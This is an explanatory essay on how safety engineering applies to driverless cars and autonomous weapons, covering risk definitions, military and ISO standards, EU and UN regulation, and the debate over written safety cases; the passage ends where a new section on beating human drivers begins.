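# Driverless Cars and Autonomous Weapons as Safety-Critical Systems

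## What makes a system safety-critical

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. Examples include heart pacemakers, aircraft flight controls and the electronics that shut down a nuclear reactor. Driverless cars and autonomous weapons are newer examples. A driverless car does all the driving within set limits, with no human responsible for watching the road. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Engineers, regulators and armed forces disagree about when either machine is fit for use, and much of that disagreement stems from differing views of what counts as a failure.

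In *Safety Critical Systems*, a 2002 conference paper, the computer scientist John Knight defined a system as safety-critical if its failure could lead to consequences that people judge unacceptable. He included the emergency telephone service, because people can die when they cannot reach an ambulance. He also included a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, whenever it helps to build a safety-critical product. He listed medical care, commercial aircraft, nuclear power and weapons as the areas where engineers had traditionally used the term.

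Weapons are an odd entry in that list. When an airliner crashes or a pacemaker stops, the machine has clearly failed, but a missile that kills someone may have done exactly what its makers and users wanted. Knight did not discuss this, and hardly needed to in a paper about software engineering. It matters, though, when applying his test to a weapon, because the test concerns the consequences of failure, and a death toll does not show which deaths resulted from failure.

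### Hazard, risk and what is left over

Safety engineers distinguish harm from a hazard, which is a condition that could cause harm. A car whose cameras cannot detect a pedestrian in dark clothing has a hazard even on an empty street. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI law, and the Pentagon both define it this way, in almost the same words. The same camera flaw is therefore a small risk on a motorway closed to pedestrians and a large one outside a school.

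Even if engineers add a second kind of sensor and lower the car's speed at night, the car will still fail to detect some pedestrians. The risk that remains after all protective measures is called residual risk. It never reaches zero, so someone has to decide whether to accept it.

The US military dropped the term "residual risk" from MIL-STD-882, its standard for system safety. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing to defence engineers on that year's revision, explained that since March 2007 the Department of Defense had required someone to accept the risk before any exposure of people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. "Residual risk" meant accepting risk at a single point, and the term encouraged programmes to "close" a hazard and stop looking for ways to reduce it further. Civil engineers kept the term, and it remains useful as long as nobody takes it to mean that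 no further risk reduction is needed.

The Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012) defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". The definition sets no numerical limit and leaves out the people who would bear the risk, who may judge it differently.

### A machine can work and still kill

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, has argued for decades, most fully in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), that engineers confuse safety with reliability. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires for a given time under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. A system can have either one without the other. A car that won't start is unreliable but safe while it sits in the driveway, and a machine that reliably follows a bad specification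 can cause accidents.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw into an embankment, and two people died. Airbus had designed the thrust reversers to work only when both main legs of the landing gear carried weight. This rule was sensible, since a reverser that opens in flight can bring an aircraft down. The spoilers, panels that press the aircraft down onto its wheels, needed either that weight or fast-spinning wheels. But the crew expected a crosswind and banked to meet it, so the aircraft came down on one leg first, and its wheels skidded on the wet runway without spinning up. For about nine seconds, the conditions for braking were not met. The software had followed its specification exactly, though it was not the only cause of the accident, because the crew had also landed fast and with a tailwind.

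Knight also traced many serious failures to defective specifications, and he thought engineers drew lessons from them too narrowly. After the Mars Climate Orbiter crashed because ground software used the wrong units, investigators told the team behind the next spacecraft to check its units. Knight replied that this would prevent a repeat of that error but would not address the real cause, an unchecked assumption. This problem is severe for designers of driverless cars and autonomous weapons, because nobody can specify in advance everything a street or battlefield may contain.

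It is therefore reasonable to demand reliability, but reliability alone does not make a system safe. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes his reason, that today's most advanced systems are "simply not reliable enough". He may well have been right, but a weapon could carry out its instructions without error and still kill the wrong people if the instructions described the intended targets badly.

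### The two machines

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the human and the machine divide the work.

| Level | The system | The human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects the system |
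| 3 | Does all the driving within its limits | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its limits and reaches a safe stop unaided | Has no driving task within those limits |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Has no driving task |

The important change comes between Levels 2 and 3, when the job of watching the road passes from the person to the machine. Many cars on sale can steer and brake automatically but are still at Level 2, so their drivers must keep watching the road. Robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel are at Level 4.

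The "limits" in the table are technically called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, below a certain speed, in any weather except snow. If it starts to snow, the car has to stop somewhere safe. Any statement about a driverless car's safety applies only to its domain, so a good record in the dry heat of Phoenix is weak evidence of how safe the car would be in Oslo in January.

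Weapons have no universally accepted equivalent of the SAE scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats this lack of agreement as a critical gap now that the Pentagon is putting more AI into its weapons. Most people start from the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

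US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that an operator can watch and call off an attack, but they still count as autonomous because they don't need permission to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else, including finding and tracking possible targets, ranking those that the operator has selected, timing the shot and homing in. Military people often describe the human as "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (supervised) or "out of the loop" (unsupervised).

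The Department's classification of a weapon as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends as much on how people use it as on what it can do. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must have selected a specific target or target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous when an officer fires it at six tanks on a particular road, and autonomous when she sends it into a valley to destroy any tank of a given model. Some "fire and forget" missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The Department still classes them as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. The directive does not cover mines, although a mine, once laid, goes off without anyone choosing its victim.

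These definitions may change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the task as a rewrite. No revised text appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the January 2023 wording is the one to use.

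### Harm as by-product and harm as function

A car exists to move people and goods, and injuring someone never helps it do that. Every injury therefore counts against the car, and an ideal car would complete every trip without hurting anyone. An injury counts even when someone else is at fault. If a pedestrian steps out without looking, a court may blame the pedestrian, but engineers will still record the collision and ask whether the car could have avoided it.

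A car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead. If the system takes half a second to detect her and apply the brakes, the car covers about 7 metres before it starts to slow. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 14 metres to stop, so it stops some 4 metres short of her. If the system first classifies her as a shadow and loses one more second, the car travels nearly 21 metres before it starts to slow, and it hits her at about 42 km/h. The late detection is the hazard and the collision is the harm. This is a failure regardless of who she was or what the car's owner wanted.

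A weapon is meant to do harm, or at least to threaten it, so only some of the harm it does can count as failure. Someone has to specify which harms do, and the US military has done so in writing.

In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense calls an accident a "mishap" and restricts the term to events that cause *unintentional* death, injury or damage. Rodriguez reported that the drafters of the 2012 revision also added "unplanned" to the definition of a hazard, to stress that mishaps are not usually planned. They made one exception, for environmental damage from planned events, so that environmental specialists could use the same method. The poisoning of a stream by a planned firing exercise is therefore a mishap, but the deaths of soldiers targeted in a planned strike are not. The standard remains at revision E, which AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page for people who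 work in defence procurement, lists with a date of 27 September 2023.

Directive 3000.09 deals with the use of force, and its central term is "unintended engagement", meaning an attack that strikes people or things which neither the commander nor the operator meant to hit. The term also covers collateral damage above an acceptable level. The Department defines failure broadly, as any loss of intended function or inability to perform as intended or designed, with causes ranging from coding errors and human error to jamming and enemy decoys. Under the directive, minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

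Both machines trade safety against usefulness, and even a car is safest when it never leaves the garage. But a car's designers can push harm towards zero while the car still does its whole job, whereas a weapon's designers cannot, because the job includes causing harm. The directive also leaves a category of harm that has no counterpart on the road. Civilian deaths from collateral damage, at a level that the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent all allow, are neither the purpose of the strike nor, under this definition, a failure. Traffic authorities also tolerate a certain number of deaths in advance, but they record each one as a crash.

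Suppose an analyst watching drone footage mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. An officer approves the attack, an operator locks the missile on to the vehicle, and the motor, guidance and fuse all work. Thirty civilians die. The missile was reliable, but the strike is the kind of event that safety measures are meant to prevent. It is unclear how the official definition classifies it. The officer intended to hit that vehicle, but she believed the people in it were soldiers, so the strike could be an unintended engagement or an intended one based on a false belief. The first reading seems better because the Department lists human error among the causes of failure, but the definition does not require it.

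The case is clearer if the officer instead sends an autonomous weapon into an area with instructions to destroy troop carriers, and the weapon's software selects the bus as a target. No commander or operator chose the bus, so the engagement was unintended under any interpretation. The software may still have met its specification, if its designers had accepted that it would mistake one bus in a thousand for a troop carrier.

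The strike on the bus is also harder to recognise as a failure than the car crash. An observer can see that a car has crashed, but has to learn who was on the bus and what the officer meant to hit, often in enemy-held territory.

### Who faces the danger

A driverless car endangers the passengers who chose to ride in it, and also pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers and road workers who did not. Some of these people may behave unpredictably, but hardly anyone on a street is trying to make the car fail.

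The people near a weapon are in less equal positions. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets until they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, when the law of war begins to protect them. Civilians near a target face the danger without having any say in it. In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school next to a naval base in Minab, Iran. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, gives no cause for the strike and does not link it to an autonomous weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Whatever the cause, the case shows that children and other civilians can be nearby when targeting goes wrong.

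An autonomous weapon can endanger soldiers on its own side by firing on them or by failing to fire when they need it. A ship's crew under attack from a salvo of missiles depends on a defensive gun that reacts faster than any sailor could, and the crew may die if the gun doesn't fire. Excessive caution is also a risk in driverless cars, though a milder one, since needless hard braking can cause a collision from behind. The foreword to MIL-STD-882E, which commits to protecting personnel from accidental death while the Department of Defense carries out its mission, chiefly concerns the people on the weapon's own side.

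### Intended purpose in European law

The same death can be a failure or a success depending on what a machine is for, so it makes sense that lawmakers would consider purpose too. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, grades AI systems by their provider's intended use and puts the heaviest duties short of a ban on "high-risk" systems. An AI system inside a product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component". In the Act's original wording, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or, as in Knight's test, if its failure or malfunction endangered people or property.

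In July 2026 the lawmakers changed the definition because, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the old text was unclear and could extend the high-risk grade too far. The *Omnibus* states that a safety function must be an intended purpose of the system, as the provider determines it, and that systems meant solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or performance optimisation have none. The amended text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows beside the old one, keeps the wording about malfunctions that endanger people, but adds that a component has a safety function only if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that triggers emergency braking clearly has such a purpose. Software that a company describes as a comfort feature has a weaker claim to a safety function, even if it steers the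 car, so the provider's description has some effect on the grade, which it would not have had under Knight's test.

Most of this has little direct effect on driverless cars, because the Act leaves them largely to vehicle law. In the 2024 wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, only a handful of the Act's articles apply to the product group that includes road vehicles. Several of those articles only oblige the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle regulations. The 2026 law amended the Act and the aviation and machinery regulations, but not the vehicle regulations.

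The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it exempts AI systems that companies or states supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives one of the reasons lawmakers stated in the preamble, which is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military matters. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same navigation system to farmers and to an army still has to comply with the Act for the farmers' version.

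## The view that safety must be argued and documented before use

A company that wants to launch a driverless car has no accident record for it, because the car has not yet carried the public. Many safety engineers hold that the company must therefore show in advance, in writing and with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. In their view, the car should stay off the road until the company has done this, even if nobody has shown that the car is dangerous.

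Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of the American standard UL 4600, holds a version of this view. So do the safety researchers at the University of York and the committees that write international standards for road vehicles.

Supporters of this view point out that a pedestrian doesn't know how the car works, as its maker does, and never agreed to take part in a trial. A design error also affects every car in the fleet at once, whereas one driver's bad habit affects only the car they drive. Test driving may never expose the error, partly because fatal crashes are so rare per mile and tests tend to repeat ordinary conditions. Airbus could have landed the A320 squarely on dry runways for years without reproducing the Warsaw accident, but an engineer at a desk could have found the problem by asking how the aircraft might land without meeting the conditions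 for braking. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) similarly argue that an aircraft engine is fit for use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that firing birds into it is only one step in showing this.

### Malfunctions and integrity levels

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018. Companies follow it voluntarily, but it carries legal weight. German law can excuse a manufacturer that could not have avoided a defect with the technology available at the time. Schildbach (2018) reports in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that experts regard the standard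 as a more or less complete record of that technology.

ISO defines an unreasonable risk as one judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Unlike the Pentagon's definition of acceptable risk, this definition depends on the views of people other than the authority in charge, but it doesn't include a method for engineers to find out what those views are.

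Engineers who follow the standard describe what a system should do, list the ways it could malfunction, and work out the driving situations in which each malfunction could hurt someone. They rate every combination on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure is how often the car is in that situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently).
- Controllability is how well an ordinary driver could avoid the harm, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

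Together the three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The standard has a lookup table for this, but Schildbach gives a shortcut: add the three numbers. A total of 10, the maximum, means ASIL D, the strictest level. A total of 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is lower, or if any rating is zero, the hazard needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

Suppose a fault makes a car brake with full force at 90 km/h on a motorway, with a lorry travelling at the same speed 25 metres behind. The car slows at 8 metres per second squared. The lorry driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The lorry hits the car 2.7 seconds after the fault began, moving about 56 km/h faster than the car. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how engineers can estimate severity from the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision. Because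 a loaded lorry is so much heavier, the collision changes the car's speed by nearly 56 km/h. People die in such crashes, so the severity is S3. Cars spend a lot of time on motorways with something close behind, so the exposure is E4.

Controllability depends on whether the car has a driver. A driver who feels it brake for no reason can press the accelerator, which in many cars overrides automatic braking. If trials showed that at least nine drivers in ten do this in time, engineers could justify C2. In a driverless car, only the lorry driver can try to prevent the crash, and he can do very little, so the rating is C3. The table also includes a gentler version of the same fault, on a 30 km/h street with a car close behind. All the ratings are illustrative, and another team's might differ by a class.

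| Unintended full braking | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, driver at the wheel | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Motorway, no driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| 30 km/h street, driver at the wheel | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | ASIL A |
| 30 km/h street, no driver | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | ASIL B |

Moving one step on any scale changes the total by the same amount. A malfunction that would kill and that nobody could control therefore gets only ASIL A if the situation is rare enough to rate E1 (severity 3 + exposure 1 + controllability 3 = 7).

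The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop the parts that could cause the hazard. For hardware, it also sets a target failure rate. At ASIL D, random faults that defeat the safety goal should occur no more than 10 times in a billion hours of operation. A million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate 365 million hours a year, so the target allows three or four such faults annually. Schildbach considers the standard's rates too high for driverless cars, although he adds that systems developed under it usually do far better. Software has no such target because it does not wear out or fail at random. Its errors are mistakes in specification or coding that are present from the start. Having separate teams write the same program gives little protection, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

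Removing the driver therefore raises the demands on the whole vehicle. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that the brakes and steering of an existing model must meet higher safety levels than they were designed for, so engineers have to reanalyse them. Switching off is also no longer a safe response to a fault. If stability control fails in an ordinary car, it can shut down and leave the driver to manage. A driverless car at 90 km/h has to keep driving until it reaches a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder, and it needs enough duplicate parts that no single fault can prevent this.

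Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose rating the car's backup in place of the driver's reactions. The rating would depend on whether the backup can bring the car to a minimal risk condition before the fault does harm. In the motorway example, it would have to notice the false braking and release the brakes in well under 2.7 seconds. They also want makers to compare how the backup is designed to behave with how it behaves on the road. A car designed always to pull onto the shoulder after a fault, for example, may only manage to stop in its lane where roadworks block the shoulder. The maker would then have to narrow its claim, collect more evidence or keep the car off such roads. Half of the researchers work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving lorry company owned by Daimler Truck, and they present the idea as a supplement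 for standards bodies to consider.

A more sensitive detector misses fewer pedestrians but causes more unnecessary braking, so the two risks have to be weighed against each other. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) sets a separate requirement for avoiding needless hard braking in a given scenario, with an integrity level from QM to ASIL D.

### Harm without malfunction

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the lawyer William Widen object to the implicit assumption in ISO 26262 that a system is safe if it carries out its design perfectly. They also note that companies tend to deal with hazards one at a time, making sure that no single one carries an unreasonable risk. A car could pass on every hazard and still be too dangerous because of the combined risk.

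In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it ignored where she had been. As a result, it did not predict in time that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers had made no provision for pedestrians away from a crossing. Nothing had broken in the sensors or the computer, so an analysis of malfunctions alone could have missed the danger.

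ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers this kind of harm. Its subject is "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", which are circumstances that expose a weakness in a system that is working as designed. Examples might be low sun behind a white lorry or a picture of a person on the side of a bus. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* how the standard divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Engineers must show that the car now copes with the dangerous scenarios they know of. They must also use simulation and varied testing to search for ones nobody has thought of, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

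The maker sets acceptance criteria, which can be qualitative or can set a maximum crash rate for each class of severity. To estimate a rate, *STEAM & MoSAFE* multiplies how often a dangerous situation arises by how often the car behaves wrongly in it. If a car meets a pedestrian in dark clothes at an unlit crossing once every 10,000 km, and fails to notice one such pedestrian in 100,000, it will drive at an unnoticed pedestrian about once every billion kilometres. Both figures must come from data, and there are none for a situation nobody has imagined.

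Searching harder for hazards helps. Hodge and colleagues used one language model to generate obstacle layouts for an autonomous machine in simulation and another to critique them, then generated new layouts similar to the ones that caused problems. The system ran on a laptop and found more hazards than the standard techniques they compared it with. Finding more hazards does not show how many remain, but a search that keeps finding new ones is a good reason to delay a launch.

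ISO 21448 also leaves the controllability problem unresolved. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), the standard mostly refers engineers back to ISO 26262 when they evaluate a risk.

### Software without a specification

Both standards become harder to apply when a machine has learned its behaviour from examples. Under ISO 26262, engineers write down requirements, break them into smaller ones, write code to meet each, and then test each piece of code against its requirement. Developers of a neural network that recognises pedestrians instead feed it a huge number of labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. A tester can check whether the network was right about a particular image, but she can't check it against a written description of what a pedestrian looks like, because no adequate description exists. A requirement to "detect all pedestrians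 within 50 metres" states the goal, but she can't trace it to anything in the software.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, contrast large AI models with systems in aerospace, rail and nuclear power, where engineers define what a system will do before they build it and the same input gives the same output. Developers of large AI models find out much of what a model can do only after training it. The paper is mainly about general-purpose models, but part of the problem also applies to a car's perception software, whose makers find its weak spots by testing.

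Average scores can hide those weak spots. If wheelchair users at night make up one in every thousand pedestrians in the test images, a network that misses all of them and nobody else still finds 99.9 per cent of pedestrians. Hodge and colleagues criticise current validation on these grounds. When developers retrain the network to fix the gap, all of its internal numbers may change, so their evidence for the earlier version no longer strictly applies. Adding a second network is a limited safeguard. ISO 26262 lets engineers meet a high integrity level with two redundant parts built to lower ones, provided the parts are sufficiently independent, but two networks trained on similar images may well miss the same people.

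Engineers often surround the network with simple conventional software that can overrule it, for example by braking for any solid object ahead. They can specify and verify this software in the usual way. But it must not stop the car for every drifting plastic bag, and it needs much the same recognition ability as the network to tell a bag from a child. The method works best for simple physical limits, such as a minimum distance from the car in front.

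ISO addressed the specification problem in ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, engineers specify and check training data much as they would code. Hodge and colleagues report that it calls for artificial edge cases to find gaps in the data and the model and to test how well the model handles unfamiliar situations. They also note that it sets out what makers must achieve but not how to verify that they have achieved it. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design and testing of the complete automated driving system in cars at Levels 3 and 4. It replaced ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 report with guidance on building safety and cybersecurity into such cars. ISO uses the labels PAS and TS for documents on subjects not yet settled enough for a full international standard, so both documents may change considerably.

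### The safety case

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, covers products that operate without human supervision, mainly driverless cars. It requires the maker to write a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It does not require any particular technology or set a pass mark for performance. The standard contains long lists of topics the argument must address, so an assessor can ask why the maker left one out.

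Safety cases began in Britain, and Feakins and colleagues date their formal introduction in the nuclear industry to 1965. The offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, and they have since spread to railways, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The reasoning is that a regulator cannot write detailed rules for every plant and the operator understands its own plant best, so the regulator sets the goal and the operator must show that it has met that goal.

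A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the brakes can stop the car within 13 metres on a wet road". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as the results of a track test. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is easy to leave out. The track results support the claim only if the test surface was as slippery as the streets and the tyres as worn as those on the road.

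The main claim for a driverless car might be that, on the mapped streets where it operates, at up to 40 km/h and in temperatures above freezing, it poses no unreasonable risk to people using marked crossings. The maker argues that the car could hit someone there only if it detected the person too late, lacked the braking to stop, could not detect the kerb, or developed a fault as it approached. Each of these possibilities needs its own claim.

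| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices anyone at a crossing from at least 20 metres away | At 40 km/h it covers 5.6 metres in the half-second before it brakes and 12.3 metres while stopping on a wet road, about 18 in all | Recordings of approaches by day and night, with children, wheelchair users and people under umbrellas, which outsiders have labelled |
| The brakes slow the car at 5 metres per second squared or more in the wet | The stopping distance above depends on this figure | Track tests on worn tyres |
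| The car slows down if a parked van hides the kerb | With only 10 metres of clear view, it can stop from 28 km/h but no faster | Simulations, and track tests with dummies |
| A single fault does not prevent the car from stopping | Another sensor and a separate brake circuit take over | Tests in which engineers disable parts on purpose |

Setting the case out like this lets other people challenge it. A reviewer might ask about someone who has fallen and is lying on the crossing. If the recordings contain no such person, the first claim is unsupported, and the maker must collect the evidence or weaken the claim. The case also makes the remaining risk explicit. Whoever approves it accepts that if a child runs out from behind a hedge 8 metres ahead, the car will hit her at about 36 km/h.

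York's researchers insist that the work of arguing for safety continues for as long as the machine is in use. If a car fails to notice a cyclist at dusk, the claims that relied on its detection no longer hold, and the maker has to change the software or restrict the operational design domain. York's method for autonomous systems, SACE, has eight stages, which include looking for hazardous interactions with the surroundings and testing the machine at the edges of its domain. Hodge and colleagues, also at York, concede that SACE gives little guidance on how to carry out the simulated tests it recommends.

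### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems in two versions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation, under a 1958 agreement, binds the countries that apply it, among them Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation, under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, is a template that each country can choose to write into its own law. A country that decides against doing so should explain why in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

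The binding version was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a timetable of "roughly one month" from the June vote, but the legal process is slower. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent draft Regulation No. 185 to the members of the 1958 agreement. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the membership at 62, so blocking it would take 13 objections. That looks unlikely, because more than half of the members voted in June, all in favour.

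The rules apply from Level 3 upwards. A maker must run a safety management system that covers the car's whole life and have it audited. The maker must also submit a safety case, show that its simulations are credible, fit the car with a recorder for safety data, and report serious incidents once the car is on the road. The car must be free of unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes the January draft, which also requires the car to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver".

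The text has no figures for any of this. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Much will therefore depend on how officials interpret a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs lists the guidance that should help them for possible adoption in March 2027, some weeks after the regulation is due to take effect.

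The approach is not new to manufacturers in the EU, where the 2022 rules published on EUR-Lex already call for documents showing that a fully automated vehicle is free of unreasonable safety risks. The United States voted for the UN text but may take a different approach. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency began work in March on its own performance requirements, which US law requires it to state in objective terms. Sidley's lawyers say the United States "almost certainly will not" write the UN text into its regulations. China's representative told the UN working party that her country was preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

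### Paperwork, bias and self-certification

Critics have long complained that safety cases turn into paperwork. Engineers use terms such as "paper safety" and "shelf-ware" for a case written to satisfy an official and never opened again. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed the key dangers, in part because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was "safe anyway".

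Nancy Leveson considers this a flaw in the method. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and psychologists have repeatedly shown that people readily find what they are looking for. She wants engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe instead.

Defenders of safety cases accept that most of these criticisms apply to bad safety cases. They reply that the argument should develop from the hazard analysis, starting early in the design, when it can still change what engineers build. They also want an assessor who did not write the case to look for counter-arguments, and they want the maker to answer each one in the document. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" to change the mindset behind them, but Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

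The reply is sound up to a point, but it relies on a competent and sceptical assessor to make the safety case useful. Without one, a safety case may be worse than nothing, because people will trust it. This is hard to test with accident figures, since industries that introduced safety cases usually tightened other rules at the same time.

It therefore matters who checks the maker's work. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule obliges them to follow UL 4600 or publish a safety case. A maker that writes its own case chooses the claims, the evidence and which objections to answer. The binding UN regulation is better because a government approval authority must review the case and may ask for further tests. But other countries then accept that authority's decision. In January, Switzerland's representative asked whether a paragraph on the authorities'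 competencies also applied to authorities in countries receiving the cars, and the British representative answered that it covered only the authority granting the approval. A car approved by the least demanding authority can therefore be sold in the other countries. Reporting after launch offers some protection, but only once the car is on the road. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of a framework that will have to evolve.

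Developers of general-purpose AI have borrowed the safety case since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to it in their safety policies, and Britain's AI Security Institute has published sketches and templates. Feakins and colleagues argue that these developers use the name but leave out much of the method. Many of their cases begin when the model is finished and say little more than that the developer tested it and found nothing seriously wrong. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence, because he thinks writing safety cases harms their reasoning. The York team replies that proper safety cases consist largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The York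 team's criticism is fair where a developer could have acted earlier, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data. It is less convincing where, as Lee and colleagues describe, nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, because engineers can't design out a hazard they can't foresee.

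## The view that beating human drivers is enough

A manufacturer may need years to assemble a convincing safety case, and people continue to die in ordinary cars in the meantime. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, about 100 a day. Some researchers and officials therefore want regulators to allow driverless cars on the road as soon as they cause fewer deaths than the human drivers they replace, even if the cars have known flaws.

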